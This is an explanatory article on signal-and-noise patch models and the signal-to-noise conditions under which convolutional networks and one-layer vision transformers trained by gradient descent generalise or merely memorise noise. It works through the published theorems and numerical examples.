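# Signal-and-noise patch models and the signal-to-noise condition for generalisation in vision transformers

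## What is a signal-and-noise patch model, and what does its signal-to-noise ratio measure?

A signal-and-noise patch model generates artificial images that theorists use to study how neural networks learn to classify. Each image is a short list of vectors, called patches. One patch carries a fixed pattern that determines the image's class, and the others hold random numbers unrelated to the class. Theorists can write down what every step of training on such data does to a small network, and can prove when the trained network will classify new images correctly. They can't do this for photographs, because nobody has an exact description of the distribution photographs come from. Researchers first used these models to study convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier that slides small filters across an image, and later to study vision transformers. The results depend mainly on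 the number N of training images and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the length of the signal vector with the typical length of a noise patch.

### From image to patches to prediction

A vision transformer handles pieces of an image the way a language model handles words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the standard version in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their network divides an image of H × W pixels into HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels and lists each patch's pixel values as a vector. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with P = 16 yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers each. A trainable linear map converts each patch vector into a new one, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. The network then passes the patch vectors, along with one extra vector called the class token,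 through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest of the three models and 32 in the largest. Each layer contains an attention step, which mixes information between patches, and a small feedforward network, which processes each patch separately. The network predicts the image's class from the final state of the class token.

In the attention step, the layer multiplies every patch by three trainable matrices and so obtains three vectors per patch: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one patch's query with another patch's key is a score. For a given query, the softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_M of all M patches into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

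a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_M))

The output for that query is the average of all the values under these weights. (Full-size transformers first divide the scores by the square root of the query length, and run several such steps, or heads, in parallel.) If all the scores are equal, every patch gets the weight 1/M. Because of the exponential, modest differences in score change the weights a great deal. With 16 patches, a patch that scores 5 higher than each of the others gets about 91 per cent of the weight.

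For proofs this is still far too much machinery. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, keep a single attention layer with a single head, average its outputs over all the queries, and take the sign of the result as the predicted class. For an image X with patches x₁, …, x_M, each a vector of d numbers, their network computes

f(X) = (1/M) Σ_l softmax(x_lᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V w_O

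where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the trainable query, key and value matrices, and w_O is a fixed vector that reduces a value to one number. The formula looks worse than it is. Write v for the product W_V w_O, which is just a vector of d numbers, and write a_j for the attention weight on patch j, averaged over the M queries. Then

f(X) = a₁⟨x₁, v⟩ + … + a_M⟨x_M, v⟩

with ⟨ , ⟩ for the inner product. Each patch contributes its inner product with v, and the attention weights fix how much each contribution counts. Training can therefore change two things, the direction v and the weights a_j.

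The model omits the class token, the position embeddings, the deeper layers and the small feed-forward network inside each layer, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, treat as absorbed into W_V. Without position embeddings, the order of the patches does not affect f(X). This discards spatial information, though the loss may matter less than it sounds. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed position embeddings from a full-size model, its ImageNet accuracy fell from about 64 to 61 per cent, measured with a linear classifier fitted to five examples per class. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, simplify further by replacing the M queries with one trainable vector p, so that the attention weights are softmax(Xp).

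### Training, testing and overfitting

Each image has a label y of +1 or −1, so the product y·f(X) is positive exactly when the network classifies the image correctly. The logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) with z = y·f(X), penalises low values of this product. It is about 0.69 when z = 0, below 0.01 when z = 5, and slightly above 5 when z = −5. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that most steeply lowers the average loss on the training images.

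Two common measures of performance on new images are the test loss, which is the average logistic loss, and the test error, which is the fraction of images that the network misclassifies. Jiang and colleagues state their theorems in terms of test loss, and Zhang and colleagues use test error. Every misclassified image has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a tiny test loss guarantees a tiny test error. However, a tiny test error does not guarantee a tiny test loss. A network that classifies every new image correctly, but always with z = 0.01, has a test error of zero and a test loss of 0.69, about the same loss as a network that always outputs zero. A network that misclassifies one image in a hundred, with z = −100 each time, has a test loss of at least 1.

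Modern networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning they have far more adjustable weights than training examples, and can fit nearly any training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that several standard networks trained on images with random labels still learned to reproduce those labels, though their test error was no better than chance. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not enough to show that a network will do well on new data, and statistics textbooks have long presented it as a symptom of overfitting. Yet networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data.

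The term "benign overfitting" comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), in which Bartlett, Long and colleagues studied when a linear rule can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule. For the shortest weight vector that fits the data, they found that this requires considerably more directions than training examples, counting only directions in which the data vary little and which hardly matter for prediction. The rule can use those directions to fit the noise in the labels without making its predictions much worse. Overfitting is harmful when the network fits the training data almost perfectly but does badly on new data.

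The theorems on these questions hold only up to constants, so they are stated in order notation. For positive quantities A and B that change with the size of the problem, A = O(B) means that A eventually stays below some constant times B, A = Ω(B) means that A eventually stays above some positive constant times B, and A = Θ(B) means both. A tilde over the letter allows extra logarithmic factors. Jiang and colleagues prove that their transformer generalises when N·SNR² = Ω(1), which means that N·SNR² eventually stays above some unspecified positive constant.

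### The data model, line by line

The model fixes two vectors in advance, μ₊ and μ₋. They have the same length, written ‖μ‖, and stand at right angles to each other. Zhang and colleagues then generate an image with M patches in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for the label y, +1 or −1.
2. Set the first patch x₁ equal to μ₊ if y = +1, and to μ₋ if y = −1. This is the signal patch.
3. Draw the remaining M − 1 patches independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_p per coordinate, with the components along μ₊ and μ₋ removed. These are the noise patches.

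The covariance matrix in step 3 is σ_p²(I − μ₊μ₊ᵀ/‖μ‖² − μ₋μ₋ᵀ/‖μ‖²), where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting the last two terms makes every noise patch orthogonal to both signals, so its inner product with either of them is zero.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the split by noting that in real images, some patches contain semantic information and others contain background artefacts. In a photograph of a car, the signal patch might be the square with a headlight in it, while the noise patches are bits of road and sky that differ between photographs and don't indicate whether there is a car. The length ‖μ‖ then corresponds roughly to the headlight's contrast, and σ_p to the strength of the background texture. This is a severe idealisation, because every image of a class contains the same signal vector, as though all photographs of cars showed the same headlight, pixel for pixel.

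The details vary between papers. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an image has only two patches, one equal to y·μ for a single vector μ and the other pure noise. Magen and colleagues set σ_p = 1 and put the signal patch at a random position, which changes nothing for a network that ignores order. Jiang and colleagues make one noise patch much stronger than the rest, with a standard deviation of 5√M·σ_p. This is meant to make the patches unequal in strength, or sparse, which they connect with the observation that attention in real transformers tends to concentrate on few patches.

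Anyone who knew μ₊ and μ₋ could classify every image without error, however weak the signal. With v = μ₊ − μ₋ and all patches weighted equally, the noise patches contribute exactly zero, and the signal patch contributes ‖μ‖² or −‖μ‖² depending on the class. The classes therefore do not overlap, even when the SNR is low. Noise makes the task difficult only because v must be learned from N examples.

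### The length and the angles of noise patches

A noise patch consists of d random coordinates, each of typical size σ_p. Its squared length is the sum of their squares, and each square averages σ_p², so the sum averages about σ_p²d. (Strictly the factor is d − 2, because of the two removed directions.) The fluctuations of the separate terms largely cancel in a long sum. The squared length strays from its average by about σ_p²√(2d), which as a fraction of the average is √(2/d) and shrinks as d grows. In high dimension, then, practically every noise patch has a length close to σ_p√d. This gives the definition

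SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d)

which is the length of the signal patch divided by the typical length of a noise patch.

A similar cancellation makes independent noise patches nearly perpendicular when d is large. The inner product of two such patches is a sum of d products, each as likely to be negative as positive, so its typical size is only σ_p²√d. Dividing by the two lengths gives a typical cosine of 1/√d. Two random vectors with a thousand coordinates are therefore almost certainly close to perpendicular, whereas two in a plane can form any angle. Cao and colleagues prove bounds that hold for all N training images at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Every squared noise length lies between half and one and a half times σ_p²d, and no inner product between the noise patches of different images exceeds 2σ_p²√(d·log(4N²/δ)) in absolute value.

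Jiang and colleagues run simulations with d = 1024, σ_p = 0.2 and 16 patches per image. An ordinary noise patch therefore has a length of 0.2 × √1024 = 6.4, give or take about 2 per cent, and the angle between two such patches is usually within about two degrees of a right angle. The SNR ranges from 0.16 to 15.6, so the length of the signal vector ranges from about 1 (0.16 × 6.4) to about 100 (15.6 × 6.4).

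| SNR | Length of signal vector | Length of ordinary noise patch | Length of the one strong noise patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 1 | 6.4 | 128 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 128 |
| 15.6 | about 100 | 6.4 | 128 |

The last column comes from the single strong noise patch, whose standard deviation is 4 in these simulations. The SNR in the theorems does not include this patch, because it is defined using σ_p, the standard deviation of the ordinary noise patches. Even at the top of the range, where the SNR is 15.6, the signal patch is shorter than the longest noise patch in the same image.

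The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues place all of μ₊ in the first coordinate. At SNR 0.16, that coordinate of the signal patch is 1, while the noise in any single coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2. The signal is therefore five times as large as the noise in that coordinate, but only about a sixth as large when one compares whole patches, which is the comparison the SNR makes. The SNR includes noise from every coordinate, even those with no signal, so it falls as d grows if nothing else changes, halving when d quadruples.

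### Two ways to fit the same training set

Cao and colleagues observe that a classifier can fit data of this kind using either the signal, which all images of a class share, or the noise, which is specific to each image. The two-patch version with equal attention weights shows how both work. Let ξ_n be the noise patch of training image n and y_n its label.

The direction v = μ₊ − μ₋ is the signal solution. It classifies every training image correctly, and every new image too, because new images contain the same two vectors.

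The noise solution is the sum of the training set's noise patches, each multiplied by its label: v = y₁ξ₁ + … + y_Nξ_N. The signal patches contribute nothing, since v is orthogonal to both signals. On training image n, the inner product ⟨ξ_n, v⟩ contains one large term, y_n‖ξ_n‖², which has the correct sign, and N − 1 small terms from the other images. With d = 1024, σ_p = 0.2 and N = 20, the large term is about 41 in size and the small ones together come to about 5.6, with either sign, so the network fits the training set comfortably. A new image has no large term, only 20 small ones that sum to about 5.7 in size. The sign of this sum is unrelated to the label, so the prediction is no better than chance.

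This is noise memorisation, and it depends on the noise being nearly orthogonal. If the small terms were large, fitting one image would disturb the fit to the others. In the worst case, all N of them have the same sign and add up to about Nσ_p²√d, which stays below the large term σ_p²d only if d exceeds N². Magen and colleagues assume that d is at least of order N², up to a logarithmic factor and a factor for the rate of wrong labels, and they give near-orthogonality as a consequence. The high dimension makes memorisation possible and also stops it from disturbing the fit to the other training images, so the training loss gives no sign of it.

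Image classifiers outside the patch model behave similarly. When labels are random, there is no signal to learn, so a network can fit them perfectly only by memorising them. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that memorise the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on unseen images, so the training data don't determine much of what such a network does on new images.

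A simple calculation suggests why N and the SNR should be considered together. Leaving out the attention weights for simplicity, we require both solutions to reach y·f(X) = 1 on every training image. The signal solution then needs a vector v of squared length 2/‖μ‖². The noise solution needs a squared length of about N/(σ_p²d), because it must include a separate component for every image. The ratio of the noise solution's squared length to the signal solution's is N·SNR²/2. Learning the signal therefore takes smaller weights than memorising the noise when there are many images or the signal is strong, and larger weights when there are few images and the signal is weak. This calculation only compares two hand-made solutions for a linear classifier. It does not show which one gradient descent will find, especially in a network whose attention weights change during training, and different networks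 need different powers of the SNR.

Researchers disagree about whether to call the good outcome "benign overfitting". All labels in the model above are correct, so a network that has learned only the signal fits the training set perfectly without memorising anything. Jiang and colleagues still use the term. Magen and colleagues object that label noise, a fraction of training labels flipped at random, is essential for testing whether a perfect fit is at odds with generalisation. They have a point, and the work of Bartlett and colleagues, where the term began, concerns noisy labels. With clean labels, the theorems address a somewhat different question, namely which of two available explanations of the data a network learns.

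### Where the model comes from, and what "feature learning" means

Cao et al. and Jiang et al. both cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, as a forerunner. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. They proposed an explanation based on images having multiple views. For example, a car can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but some do not. In their data, each class has two feature vectors. Each feature appears in a few patches, and most of the other patches contain Gaussian noise and faint traces of features that are largely irrelevant to the label.

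In their simplest illustration, 80 per cent of the images contain both features of their class, 10 per cent contain only the first and 10 per cent only the second. A network quickly learns one feature per class, determined by its random initialisation, and so classifies 90 per cent of the training images correctly. The remaining 10 per cent are too few to teach it the other feature, so it fits them by memorising their noise. The network therefore both learns signal and memorises noise, and it reaches 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but 90 per cent on new data.

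The later models keep the patches but use only two classes, with one feature each. This makes exact conditions possible, but it also removes the need for a nonlinear classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li built their data so that no linear classifier could learn them, because the faint traces of features, summed over all patches, outweigh the signal, and a network needs a nonlinear function to suppress them. In the reduced model, the linear rule v = μ₊ − μ₋ is perfect, so any advantage a transformer has there cannot come from expressing a rule that a linear classifier can't.

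Work in this line goes by the name of feature learning theory, in contrast to an older approach that treats a network as nearly linear in its weights. If the weights W stay close to their random starting values W₀, then

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩

where ∇f(W₀, x) lists how strongly the output reacts to each weight at the start. These reactions act as features of the input x. Chance fixes them before training begins, and training merely chooses how to combine them. The mathematics is then that of kernel methods, a well-understood family of techniques, and the fixed features define what theorists call the neural tangent kernel. In feature learning the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change. For the patch model this has a concrete meaning: the network starts with weights that have no particular relation to μ₊ or μ₋, and learns the signal in so far as those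 weights turn towards it.

Allen-Zhu and Li give experimental evidence that real networks learn features rather than just combining fixed ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared averaging ten separately trained models with training the sum of the ten as one large model. For one kernel version of a network, a single model reached 69.2 per cent accuracy, the average 73.3 and the jointly trained sum 74.7, which is consistent with the gain coming simply from having more fixed features. For an ordinary network the figures were 95.2, 96.3 and 95.0, so joint training lost the whole benefit of averaging. These results are evidence against the kernel explanation of why averaging helps, but they are less direct evidence about overfitting.

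Training is harder to analyse without the kernel approximation. Kernel training is a convex problem, with no misleading local minima, and theorists can often say which solution it reaches without tracing the path. The loss of a network that learns features is not convex, and Cao and colleagues found that the existing general results about which solutions such training reaches were insufficient for their purpose. They therefore had to follow gradient descent step by step, with one set of numbers tracking progress on the signal and another tracking progress on each image's noise.

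## How did the ratio come to decide generalisation in convolutional networks?

Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Theorists can therefore study that rule directly, without following each step of training. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021) used this approach in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* to work out when overfitting is benign for a linear classifier. For convolutional networks, Cao and colleagues (2022) analysed training step by step and showed that the outcome depends on the product N·SNR^q, where q describes the network's activation function.

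### The network and its filters

The data are the two-patch images described above: one patch is y·μ, the other is pure noise orthogonal to μ, and all labels are correct. The network has K filters for each class, and each filter is a vector w of d numbers. A filter takes its inner product with each of the two patches and passes the results through the activation function

σ(z) = max(0, z)^q, with q > 2

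which turns negative numbers into zero and raises positive ones to the power q. The network averages these values over the K filters of a class to get a score for that class, and its output f(X) is the score for class +1 minus the score for class −1. Training changes only the filters. They start as random vectors whose entries have a small standard deviation σ₀.

Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, and nothing else. Those patches are ±μ and the N noise patches ξ₁, …, ξ_N. After any number of steps, then, a filter belonging to class j (where j is +1 or −1) has the form

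w = w⁽⁰⁾ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρ_N·ξ_N/‖ξ_N‖²

Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. The first term, w⁽⁰⁾, is the filter's random starting value. The signal coefficient γ measures how far the filter has moved towards its own class's signal, and each noise coefficient ρ_i measures how far it has adapted to the noise patch of training image i. Dividing by the squared lengths puts the coefficients on a common scale, so γ is exactly the amount by which training has raised the filter's inner product with j·μ, and ρ_i is approximately the change in its inner product with ξ_i. The value of ρ_i is only approximate because the noise patches are not perfectly orthogonal to one another.

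The decomposition replaces the d numbers in each filter with N + 1 coefficients, which all start at zero. γ never decreases, and neither does ρ_i for images of the filter's own class. For images of the other class, ρ_i never increases, and it doesn't fall far, because the activation function returns zero once the inner product is negative and the filter then stops responding to that patch. These coefficients are easier to work with than the raw inner products, because the inner product between a filter and ξ_i can both rise and fall during training.

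### The race between signal and noise

The update rules for the two kinds of coefficient differ in one important respect. Let η be the step size and s_i the steepness of the loss on image i, which is about 1/2 when the output is near zero and approaches zero once the network fits the image well. In one step,

- γ grows by (η/NK)·‖μ‖² times the sum, over all N images, of s_i·σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩)
- ρ_i grows by (η/NK)·‖ξ_i‖²·s_i·σ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩), if image i belongs to the filter's class

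where σ′(z) = q·z^(q−1) for positive z. Every image of the class pushes γ upwards, but only image i pushes ρ_i. This is where the factor N in the condition comes from.

Early in training every s_i is about 1/2. Let A be the largest inner product between any filter of a class and that class's signal, and let B be the largest inner product between any of those filters and one particular noise patch of that class. Up to constants, A then grows by η‖μ‖²A^(q−1)/K per step, and B by ησ_p²d·B^(q−1)/(NK). The inner product of a random filter with a fixed vector is proportional to the vector's length, so A starts near σ₀‖μ‖ and B near σ₀σ_p√d.

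A quantity that starts at A₀ and grows at the rate c·A^(q−1), with q above 2, reaches order one after a time of about 1/(c·A₀^(q−2)). Substituting the rates and starting values gives

T_signal ≈ K / (η·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q)

T_noise ≈ N·K / (η·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ_p√d)^q)

and hence

T_noise / T_signal ≈ N·SNR^q

The step size, the number of filters and the initial scale cancel. If N·SNR^q is large, the filters learn the signal long before they can memorise any single noise patch, and if it is small, they memorise the noise first.

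The growth law prevents the slower coefficient from catching up later. For q = 3 the solution is A = A₀/(1 − t/T), where T is the take-off time. A has only doubled by t = T/2 and has grown tenfold by t = 0.9T, and then it shoots up. Suppose N·SNR³ = 10. When the signal takes off, only a tenth of the noise's take-off time has passed, and the noise's inner product has grown by about 11 per cent. From then on the network fits the training images through the signal, the steepness s_i falls towards zero, and all the coefficients nearly stop changing.

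The actual proof has the same two stages. In the first stage, Cao and colleagues show that no noise coefficient can exceed half of σ₀σ_p√d before a certain time, and that the signal coefficient of the leading filter reaches 2 in less than half that time. In the second stage, the s_i are no longer constant, so the simple growth law fails, and the proof bounds the sum of the training loss over all remaining steps. Because the noise coefficients can grow only while there is loss left to reduce, this keeps them within about twice their earlier bound.

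### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues prove that if N·SNR^q exceeds a logarithmic factor, then with probability at least 1 − 1/d, gradient descent reaches a point where the training loss is below any chosen ε and the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−N²). At that point, the signal coefficient of the leading filter in each class is at least of order one, and every noise coefficient is still of the tiny order σ₀σ_p√d. The test bound follows because a new image contains the same signal as the training images of its class, and the noise patches, old or new, contribute so little that the outputs differ by at most 1. That difference can raise the loss by a constant factor, which Cao and colleagues round up to 6. The term exp(−N²) covers the rare images with unusually unfavourable noise.

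The second theorem covers the case where 1/(N·SNR^q) exceeds a logarithmic factor. Training still drives the training loss below ε, but now every training image has a filter whose coefficient for its noise patch is of order one, while the signal coefficients stay at the scale of the random start. The test loss is at least 0.1 throughout. The proof shows that for at least half of all new images, both class scores are at most 1, so the loss on each is at least 0.31. The theorem bounds only the test loss, not the number of new images the network misclassifies.

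Neither theorem applies in a band of logarithmic width between the two cases. Cao and colleagues call the change from one side to the other a sharp phase transition, and it is sharp in the sense that the same product, N·SNR^q, determines the outcome on both sides.

For q = 3 and an SNR of 0.1, N·SNR³ is N/1,000, so the network needs about 1,000 training images if one ignores constants. With q = 4 it would need about 10,000. But the explicit inequality in the proof contains a factor of 2^(2q+6), which is 4,096 for q = 3 and raises the 1,000 images to about four million, before the logarithmic terms are counted. Constants in proofs of this kind are rarely optimised, so the larger figure isn't a prediction either. The theorem shows how the required N scales with the SNR, but very little about its actual size.

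### What the proof assumes

The theorems also require N and K to be at least a power of log d, a small enough step size, and a starting scale σ₀ within a window. If σ₀ is too large, the random start influences the output too much. If it is too small, the interference between different noise patches outweighs the initial inner products, and the growth calculation for the noise no longer holds. For q = 3 this window is non-empty only if d is at least of order K⁴N⁴, up to logarithms, which is the condition the paper places on d.

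This is the most demanding assumption. With 1,000 images, N⁴ is 10¹², even before the factor for the number of filters, whereas a 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 numbers. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data whose dimension far exceeds the number of examples, and argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic. The patch model's theorems therefore describe the limit of very high dimension, and whether the same product matters at ordinary dimensions has to be tested empirically.

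### Ordinary ReLU and flipped labels

Few practical networks use max(0, z)³. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which is the case q = 1. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed the same architecture with this activation in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. They also let the noise patches point partly along μ and flipped each training and test label with a small probability p, so no classifier can have a test error below p.

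Their theorem has three parts. Gradient descent drives the training loss below any chosen ε, so the network fits the flipped labels too. If N‖μ‖⁴ is at least a constant times σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most

p + exp(−N‖μ‖⁴/(C·σ_p⁴d))

for some constant C, which is close to the best possible value. If N‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller constant times σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1. Unlike the second theorem for q > 2, this lower bound does concern misclassified images.

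The quantity N‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) equals N·d·SNR⁴, so the outcome now depends on the dimension d as well as on N and the SNR.

The earlier proof cannot deliver this result, because it relies on a leading filter running ahead of the others. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for every positive input, however large, so all filters that react to a patch learn from it at the same speed, and a head start brings no advantage. Kou and colleagues therefore track a ratio instead of a leader. In each step γ grows in proportion to ‖μ‖², and the sum of a filter's positive noise coefficients grows in proportion to σ_p²d. Both draw on a constant fraction of the N images, since a filter that reacts to a noise patch of its own class at the start of training keeps reacting to it until the end. Hence

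γ / (ρ₁ + … + ρ_N) ≈ SNR²

up to constants, for every filter and throughout training, where the sum runs over the positive noise coefficients. Signal learning and memorisation go on side by side, and neither stops the other.

The threshold follows from this ratio. At the end of training the network has fitted every image, mostly through its own noise patch, with positive noise coefficients that add up to about N in each filter. The ratio then makes γ about N·SNR², and that is the signal's contribution on a new image. The new image's noise patch is nearly orthogonal to each of the N memorised ones. It picks up N small terms of size about 1/√d with random signs, which add up to about √(N/d). The signal outweighs the noise if

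N·SNR² > √(N/d)

and squaring both sides gives N·d·SNR⁴ > 1, the condition in the theorem. The Gaussian tail supplies the exponential in the error bound.

Take N = 20, d = 10,000 and an SNR of 0.1, again ignoring constants. On a training image, the image's own noise contributes about 1 and the signal about 0.2. On a new image, the signal still contributes about 0.2, but the noise contributes only about 0.04, with either sign. The network therefore fits its training set largely by memorising, wrong labels included, and still classifies most new images correctly. This is benign overfitting in the stricter sense that Magen and colleagues require. At the same SNR, the network with q = 3 needed about 1,000 training images.

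Generalisation also occurs where the comparison of weight sizes for linear classifiers would suggest failure. Kou and colleagues assume that d is at least of order N² and at least of order N‖μ‖²/σ_p², up to logarithmic factors. The second requirement means that N·SNR² is small, which is the regime where memorising takes smaller weights than learning the signal. In high dimension, however, the memorised noise hardly affects how new images are classified. The transformer theorem of Jiang and colleagues covers the opposite regime, where N·SNR² is above a constant.

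### How the signal survives wrong labels

An image with a flipped label pushes γ in the wrong direction because it contains μ but is labelled −1. If such images were hard to fit, their loss gradients would stay large while those of the correctly labelled images shrank, and a few wrong labels could cancel the signal.

Kou and colleagues show that training corrects this imbalance. When the network fits one image better than another, the loss on the better-fitted image becomes less steep, so its noise coefficients grow more slowly and the other image catches up. The proof shows that the difference in y·f(X) between any two training images stays below 5 throughout training, so the steepness of the loss differs by at most a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Every image therefore has roughly comparable influence on γ, and the correctly labelled majority determines its direction. Because the worst-case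 factor is so large, the proof works only for a small flip rate, so the theorem requires p to be below an unspecified constant.

In a simulation with N = 20, p = 0.1, σ_p = 1, ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, the difference stayed below 6 over 100 steps. The training loss went to zero, and the test error reached 0.1, the best possible value. The theorem does not cover these settings, since d is smaller than N² = 400 and N·SNR² is 5, so the balancing effect seems to hold under a wider range of conditions than those proved.

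Wrong labels also rule out the common method of bounding test error by showing that it is close to training error, because here the training error is zero and the test error is at least p. Kou and colleagues instead calculate the test error from the final sizes of the coefficients. Their lower bound uses a shifting argument. When the signal is too weak, there is a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ_p, such that for every noise patch ξ at least one of ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v produces enough output to outweigh the signal. A shift this short barely changes the distribution of the noise, so the noise must outweigh the signal in at least 22 per cent of new images. In half of those cases, the noise pushes the output towards the wrong class.

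### Why the activation function changes the exponent

The exponent q in N·SNR^q has two sources. Two of the powers arise because a gradient descent step moves the filter along a patch, which raises the filter's inner product with that patch by an amount proportional to the patch's squared length. The other q − 2 arise because the longer vector starts with the larger inner product. When q is above 2, a filter's learning speed rises faster than in proportion to its current inner product, so this head start gives the longer vector a further advantage. Setting q = 2 in the same growth calculation removes that advantage and leaves ordinary exponential growth, with rates that differ by a factor of N·SNR², but neither theorem covers that case.

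ReLU also removes the head start, but signal learning and noise memorisation no longer compete. Both continue to the end of training, and the threshold depends on how much the memorised noise disturbs the prediction for a new image, which in turn depends on d. The flipped labels do not cause this change, because the theorem also holds for p = 0.

| | Activation max(0, z)³ (Cao and colleagues) | ReLU (Kou and colleagues) |
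|---|---|---|
| Quantity that must be large | N·SNR³ | N·d·SNR⁴ |
| Images needed if ‖μ‖ halves | 8 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Images needed if d doubles, with ‖μ‖ and σ_p fixed | 2.8 times as many | twice as many |
| Noise memorised when the network generalises | almost none | every training image's |
| Labels | all correct | a small fraction flipped |
| Measure of success | test loss | test error |
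| Required dimension, up to logarithms | K⁴N⁴ | the larger of N² and N‖μ‖²/σ_p² |

Two networks with the same architecture, trained by the same method on nearly the same data, thus have thresholds of different forms. A signal-to-noise condition depends on the particular network as much as on the data. Attention changes the growth law again, because in the single-layer transformer the attention weight on a patch multiplies that patch's contribution to the gradient, and this weight changes during training.

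## What condition has been proved for a vision transformer?

Jiang and colleagues prove that a vision transformer with a single attention layer reaches a test loss near zero when N·SNR² is large enough, and keeps a test loss of constant size when this product is small enough. The network fits its training images equally well in both cases.

### One layer, three trained matrices

The network is the simplified transformer introduced earlier. Its output f(X) is the sum of the inner products ⟨x_j, v⟩, weighted by the attention weights a_j. The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K determine these weights, and the value matrix W_V determines the direction v = W_V w_O. Gradient descent trains all three matrices at once, starting from small random values, while w_O stays fixed. At the start all scores are close to zero, so every patch gets an attention weight of about 1/M. The output for every image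 is also close to zero.

Training the three matrices together makes the proof long, because how each one changes depends on the other two. Several earlier analyses of transformers avoided this by merging W_Q and W_K into one matrix or by starting both at the identity matrix. The most closely related of them used a different loss and a special starting point, and it covered only the case where the network generalises.

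The softmax is the only nonlinear step. If the attention weights never changed, f would be a linear classifier applied to the average of the patches.

The model lacks a class token, position embeddings, depth, a feedforward network, normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The lack of residual connections matters for the argument because a patch with an attention weight of zero then has no influence on the prediction, so attention can remove noise completely. With a residual connection, every patch would still reach the output, whatever its attention weight.

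The data are the images of M patches described earlier, with all labels correct and one noise patch 5√M times as strong as the others. M and the length of w_O stay fixed as the problem grows. The number of images N must be at least a power of log d, and the dimension d must be much larger than N.

### The two theorems

Let η be the step size and ε the target training loss, which must be at most one over a power of log d. Jiang and colleagues prove two statements, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d over the random training images and starting weights.

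- **Benign overfitting.** If N·SNR² = Ω(1), then after T = Θ(1/(ηε‖μ‖²‖w_O‖²)) steps the training loss is at most ε and the test loss is o(1), which means that it tends to zero as the problem grows.
- **Harmful overfitting.** If 1/(N·SNR²) = Ω(1), then after T = Θ(N/(ηεσ_p²d‖w_O‖²)) steps the training loss is again at most ε, but the test loss is Θ(1). The proof gives a value of at least 0.1.

Both theorems describe the network when the training loss first reaches ε. They do not cover training that continues far beyond that point.

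### Why the number of images multiplies the signal

The condition follows from how v changes in a single step. For simplicity, take w_O to have length 1. As in the convolutional case, let s_n be the steepness of the loss on image n, which is about 1/2 early in training. Then, in one step,

- ⟨μ₊, v⟩ grows by (η/N)·‖μ‖² times the sum of s_n·a over all images of class +1, where a is the attention weight on the signal patch of image n
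- ⟨ξ, v⟩, for a noise patch ξ of training image n, moves in the direction of the label y_n by about (η/N)·‖ξ‖²·s_n·a, where a is the attention weight on that noise patch

As in the convolutional network, every image of the class increases ⟨μ₊, v⟩, while a noise patch's inner product with v depends almost entirely on the image containing that patch. The signal's inner product with v therefore grows in proportion to N‖μ‖², and an ordinary noise patch's grows in proportion to σ_p²d.

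Early in training, when each attention weight is about 1/M and about N/2 images belong to the class, the two growth rates are

signal: η‖μ‖²/(4M) per step

ordinary noise patch: ησ_p²d/(2NM) per step

The ratio of the two rates is N·SNR²/2. The factor 1/M appears in both and cancels, as does the squared length of w_O when it is not 1.

The strong noise patch has a squared length 25M times that of an ordinary noise patch, so its inner product with v grows 25M times as fast. The signal outpaces it only if N·SNR² exceeds 50M, which is 800 with 16 patches. With the simulation values d = 1024 and σ_p = 0.2, and with N = 20 and an SNR of 1, ⟨μ₊, v⟩ grows by 0.64η per step, the inner product with an ordinary noise patch by 0.064η, and the inner product with the strong noise patch by 25.6η. The signal therefore grows ten times as fast as ordinary noise but a fortieth as fast as the strong patch.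 The definition of the SNR leaves out the strong patch, so its effect is absorbed into the constant that N·SNR² must exceed. The figure of 800 is only an estimate from the starting speeds, but it is close to 1,000, the value of N·SNR² at which Jiang and colleagues draw the dividing line in their simulations.

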